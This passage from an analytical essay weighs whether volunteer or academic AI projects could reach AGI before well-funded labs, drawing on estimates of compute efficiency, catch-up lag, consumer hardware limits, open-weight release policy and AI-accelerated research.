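Pooled networks could now run some of those tests, since Moonlight's training run took about a fifth as much compute as Covenant-72B's. Smaller experiments suit volunteers even better, because separate runs don't have to exchange anything until they finish, as with Stockfish's test games. The large tests are harder to pool, since a method that works with rare, compressed exchanges may behave differently in an ordinary data center. A closed lab would probably want to repeat the test before relying on the result for its own run.

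## Could a decentralized group build AGI first, or only spread it?

Volunteers can find and test some training methods with the compute they have, but training Grok 4 took about a thousand times more compute than any pooled training run has used. A decentralized group, meaning a volunteer or academic project with no large company behind it, could still reach AGI in four ways.

| Route | What would have to be true |
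|---|---|
| A cheap breakthrough | Somebody outside the labs finds a far more efficient way to train, can show that it works without a huge test, and uses it before the labs do |
| A system built around an almost sufficient model | A lab sells or releases a model that needs only better software to become AGI, and hasn't written that software itself |
| A pooled training run | Millions of people lend their machines, and the pool grows faster than the labs' data centers |
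| Later arrival | A lab builds AGI, and then either the cost of copying it falls or somebody releases the weights |

Most of the evidence supports later arrival, and a group that took this route would be spreading AGI and not building it first.

### Why cheaper training also helps the leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, work out who gains as training gets cheaper. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better chips gave developers more FLOP per dollar, and better algorithms got more performance out of each FLOP. For a developer who spends i dollars, performance is

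p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into FLOP and f_a converts FLOP into performance. Both improve every year, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more groups can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance. So an improvement that lets volunteers afford an old capability also lets the richest developers reach a new one.

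Suppose a model with some new capability would cost $10 billion to train today, and training efficiency improves tenfold a year. Three developers keep their budgets fixed.

| | Budget for one run | Reaches the capability | Cost of its year-4 run at today's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | $1 billion | After 1 year | $10 trillion |
| Mid-sized company | $100 million | After 2 years | $1 trillion |
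| Volunteer project | $1 million | After 4 years | $10 billion |

When the volunteers finally get the capability, the lab's run is still worth a thousand times more than theirs, as it was at the start. The volunteers' lag depends on only two numbers:

lag in years = log(R) / log(g)

R is how many times more the lab spends, and g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. With R at 1,000 and g at 10, the lag is three years. Faster progress shortens the lag but can't eliminate it as long as the lab spends more.

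Assuming fixed budgets favors the volunteers. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020 and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, a nearly threefold rise each year. If the lab in the example tripled its budget every year, it would reach the capability in eight months and the volunteers' lag would grow to 3.3 years. Pilz and colleagues also note that the largest developers keep some of their algorithms private and design some of their own chips, so outsiders don't get every improvement.

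Outsiders can catch up completely where extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have barely improved them since. But a ceiling only helps followers match the leader after the leader has reached it. In this model, the volunteers would be first only if the lab stopped training, and in the fixed-budget example it would have to stop for more than three years.

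### How fast the cost of catching up falls

The length of the lag depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls, and estimates of that rate vary widely. The standard estimate, from Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the pretraining compute needed fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Barnett works, used models from 2023 to 2025 and tried to include gains from the later stages of training. For each level of Artificial Analysis's index, the study fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average, with weights that the author chose by judgement. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80%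 interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind was the main critic. He first attributed the high figures to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which he thought had used an unusually large amount of compute for their ability. The average was still 44-fold without them, and he withdrew the point. His other objections are stronger. Newer models may have been trained more for the benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute for each answer. Shah still agreed that threefold is too low, and his own forecast implied about 13-fold.

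After reviewing these and other estimates, Epoch AI estimated about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, but it has little confidence in any of the estimates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, scored about the same and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extending that rate to a full year gives an absurd 240-million-fold improvement.

Even the highest of the main estimates leaves volunteers well behind a lab with a thousand times their compute.

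| Yearly fall in compute | Source | Lag with a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 3.0 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 years |

At 200-fold, the top of the MIRI interval, the lag would still be about 16 months.

Some of this fall in cost comes from distillation, which requires a teacher model that someone else has already trained, and these estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. A fast catch-up rate therefore helps later developers but is little evidence of who will build AGI first.

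### What a gaming computer can run

People who can download and run a model get its abilities without having to train it. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. The lag was about six months on Artificial Analysis's index, seven on GPQA and twelve in a ranking based on human votes. Epoch warns that the real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

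Memory limits the size of the model such a card can run. The RTX 5090 has about 30 gigabytes, of which the model's record of the text takes 6.6 and other software takes 2. The rest can hold about 40 billion weights at roughly four bits each. This assumes a text of 8,000 tokens, but some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens per answer. At that length, Epoch estimates the record at 15 gigabytes. By the same arithmetic, only about 25 billion weights would then fit.

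The practitioner Ahmad Osman expects slower progress than Epoch's figure suggests. According to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of his talk, he predicted that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, about 18 months after Z.ai released it, and called this conservative. GLM-5.2 was itself some months behind the closed labs' models, so on his estimate a gaming card would trail the frontier by closer to two years.

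People without a suitable graphics card also benefit, because models are getting cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

If AGI followed these trends, people could run something equivalent at home a year or two after the first AGI appeared. That may be too optimistic if AGI depends on many copies working together for days, which one graphics card could not handle. A company would also have to release a small model of that quality, since companies such as Alibaba, Microsoft, Google and LG made nearly all the small models in Epoch's comparison.

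### A breakthrough outside the labs

Outsiders could break the pattern with a breakthrough that the labs lacked. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined a milder version of this problem, asking whether companies such as MiniMax and Z.ai, with about a tenth of the leading labs' compute, could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the labs' methods or distilling their models. Only invention offers much chance of overtaking the labs, but any of the three could narrow the gap if it helped developers with less compute more than those with more.

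Epoch doubts that poorer developers will invent faster than richer ones, because they need compute for experiments and have to compete for researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for the cost of living.

A company copying a rival's new method would need perhaps three months to train its own model, even if it understood the method on the day of release, and the rival would keep working in the meantime. Closed labs can copy too, especially from developers who publish everything.

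Distillation helps poorer developers most, and Epoch thinks it can cut the compute they need severalfold. Epoch concludes that this probably narrows a tenfold compute gap without closing it, though it doesn't rule out a surprise. The outlook is much worse for communities. If distillation cut compute needs by a factor of five, a tenfold gap would shrink to twofold, which one good idea might cover, but a thousandfold gap would shrink only to 200-fold.

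Past improvements have not been that large. According to Epoch AI, the transformer gave a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that early reasoning training gave roughly a tenfold gain on GPQA and MATH. A volunteer group would need an improvement bigger than both for its pooled training run to match a frontier run.

Big gains can also be hard to see in small experiments. In one study, the transformer's advantage over the design it replaced was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2, so a group limited to such models could have had the idea and reasonably dropped it. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many other ideas that looked good at small scale but failed at large scale.

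The weakest premise, though, is that outsiders could keep the lead. An open community works in public, so to stay ahead it would have to finish a large training run before the labs read about its method and used it with a thousand times the compute. A group that kept its method secret would have a better chance, but it would be a small closed lab rather than an open community.

Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, reaches a similar view, although he works on Ai2's Olmo models and supports open development. He thinks the best open models will stay six to nine months behind closed ones, which he considers by far the most likely outcome. He says open models would need a fundamental innovation to win, such as training that costs a hundred times less or a practical way to merge and share expert models. He considers predicting such an innovation closer to speculation than science.

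### Shared research among Chinese companies

Lambert also makes the best case that developers with less compute could do better than Epoch's odds suggest. He argues that the reports Chinese open-weight labs publish save them from repeating each other's experiments, which use the largest share of a developer's compute.

Suppose a closed lab has 10 units of compute and five open-weight labs have 1 unit each, with each open lab spending 0.8 on experiments and 0.2 on its final run. Working alone, each open lab has a tenth of the closed lab's compute. If all five shared every result and never repeated an experiment, each would benefit from 4 units of experiments plus its own final run, or 4.2 units, and the gap would fall to 2.4-fold. If only half of the other labs' experiments were useful, each would benefit from 2.6 units and the gap would be nearly fourfold.

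This advantage is real, but the calculation overstates it by assuming that the closed lab learns nothing from the published reports. Each open-weight lab's final run is also still a tenth the size of the closed lab's. Lambert therefore wants a consortium to train one shared model, which he thinks may become the only affordable way for open models to compete. He says companies haven't done this because building the best model means fitting it closely to their own chips, data and software, and changing all of them quickly.

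Lambert thinks the Chinese companies that share their work are the most likely source of a discovery that would change who wins. But if one of them reached AGI first, the builder would be a company with tens of thousands of chips, not a decentralized group. Volunteers could read its reports and, if it released the weights, use the model.

### A system around somebody else's model, and a pooled run

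Of these routes, only building a system around an existing model has recently let an outsider lead a general-purpose benchmark, as Land did for nine days. It is also cheap, because the lab has already paid for training. The weakest premise in the case for this route is that the lab would leave the last step undone, since labs also write such software for their own models, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra.

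Outsiders also need access to the model, and they can lose it quickly. In 2026, the American government abruptly barred all foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own staff, from the company's top models, then soon reversed the decision, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit a preview of GPT-5.6 to selected partners. A model close to AGI would probably be the hardest for outsiders to get.

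The least plausible assumption behind a pooled training run is that enough people would join, since matching even Grok 4 would take millions of gaming cards and frontier runs keep growing. A long halt at the labs would improve the pool's odds, as in the example with fixed budgets, but the pool would also need resources for its own experiments.

### If companies stopped releasing weights

Communities do most of their work on models that companies choose to publish, and companies change their minds about publishing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in a July 2024 essay that open models were the way forward. Epoch AI reports that by April 2026, Meta was apparently planning to keep its next model closed and offer open versions "eventually". Alibaba kept its strongest model private for the first time that spring. Baidu had earlier gone the other way and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's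 example.

Governments may decide how far open models spread. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's best models, and that officials had also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The proposed limits covered both open and closed models but might apply only to future ones, and it was unclear whether they would take effect. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* explains that the proposal mattered outside China because Chinese developers were then supplying practically all up-to-date open language models.

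Beijing has reasons both to restrict open models and to allow them. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told The News International that China will have to face the fact that some models will eventually become dangerous. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* notes that restrictions could undermine China's offer of open models as a development tool for poorer countries. Later in July, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that the same speech demanded security and control, and concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so any rule in place by then had not stopped the strongest open release of the year. In December Amazon released Ergo, which makes the supply of open models a little less dependent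 on China.

If labs stopped releasing open weights, communities would keep the models they had, since nobody can recall downloaded weights. They could go on fine-tuning and merging the last good models and teaching them about recent events. They could also distil from whatever models the closed labs still sold and build scaffolds around them. But if releases had ended in December 2026, the best open model would have been about three months behind the frontier then and about fifteen months behind a year later, minus any gains from retraining.

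Without company releases, communities would lack new large-scale pretraining. Ai2, IFM and pooled projects could still publish base models, but Olmo 3 and Covenant-72B both probably trailed the frontier by a year or more when they came out. The delay before the public got a new capability would therefore probably grow from months to a year or more, and possibly to the several years shown in the table of catch-up rates.

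However, a rule against foreign access might not keep the weights in China. If Chinese companies still gave them to users at home, a single user could leak them, as someone did with LLaMA's weights in 2023.

### Whether AI researchers would help outsiders

AI systems that do AI research could make all these estimates wrong, and it isn't obvious who would benefit most. Small groups lack staff as well as chips, and a downloadable model that could design and run experiments would do the work of researchers for them almost for free. Prime Intellect's coding agents have already narrowly beaten the human entries in a version of the NanoGPT speedrun.

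But AI systems that do research need chips, so the groups with the most chips can run the most of them. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* considers AI that could replace each human researcher at a company with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast, equivalent to 900 people. A lab with 1,000 researchers would then have the equivalent of 900,000, while a volunteer project with the same AI and a thousandth of the lab's chips would have about 900. That is a large team by volunteer standards, but the project would be further behind the lab than it is now, because talent is the resource in which outsiders currently come closest to the labs, with thousands of capable people working in the open.

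The labs can also use their own models for research before they release them, so they get better AI help sooner than outside developers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. Epoch AI expects the gains from using AI in research to widen the gap between rich and poor developers over the next few years, even if the gap in compute stays the same.

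Whether a decentralized group could build AGI first depends largely on whether AI software can keep improving itself without more chips. Economists of AI describe this with a number, r, where each doubling of total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2ʳ. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If r is 1.2, a doubling of effort raises efficiency 2.3-fold, so the next doubling takes less time and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, efficiency rises only 1.7-fold, so each doubling takes longer and progress slows. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

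Epoch AI thinks these estimates have errors in both directions. The estimates probably understate how fast software has improved, which makes r too low. They also leave out gains from scaling up a few designs such as the transformer, which makes r too high. Epoch leans towards thinking compute is a strong limit, but still gives about a 15% chance of something like a 100,000-fold software improvement in a year.

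If compute is a strong limit on progress, the labs keep their advantage because they have the chips. If it is a weak limit, a small group with a good enough open model could improve it very quickly on modest hardware, which is probably the best case for a decentralized AGI. But the labs could start the same process earlier, with a stronger model and far more copies of it. To get there first, the small group would need a model past the point where r exceeds 1 before any lab had used one to start this process.
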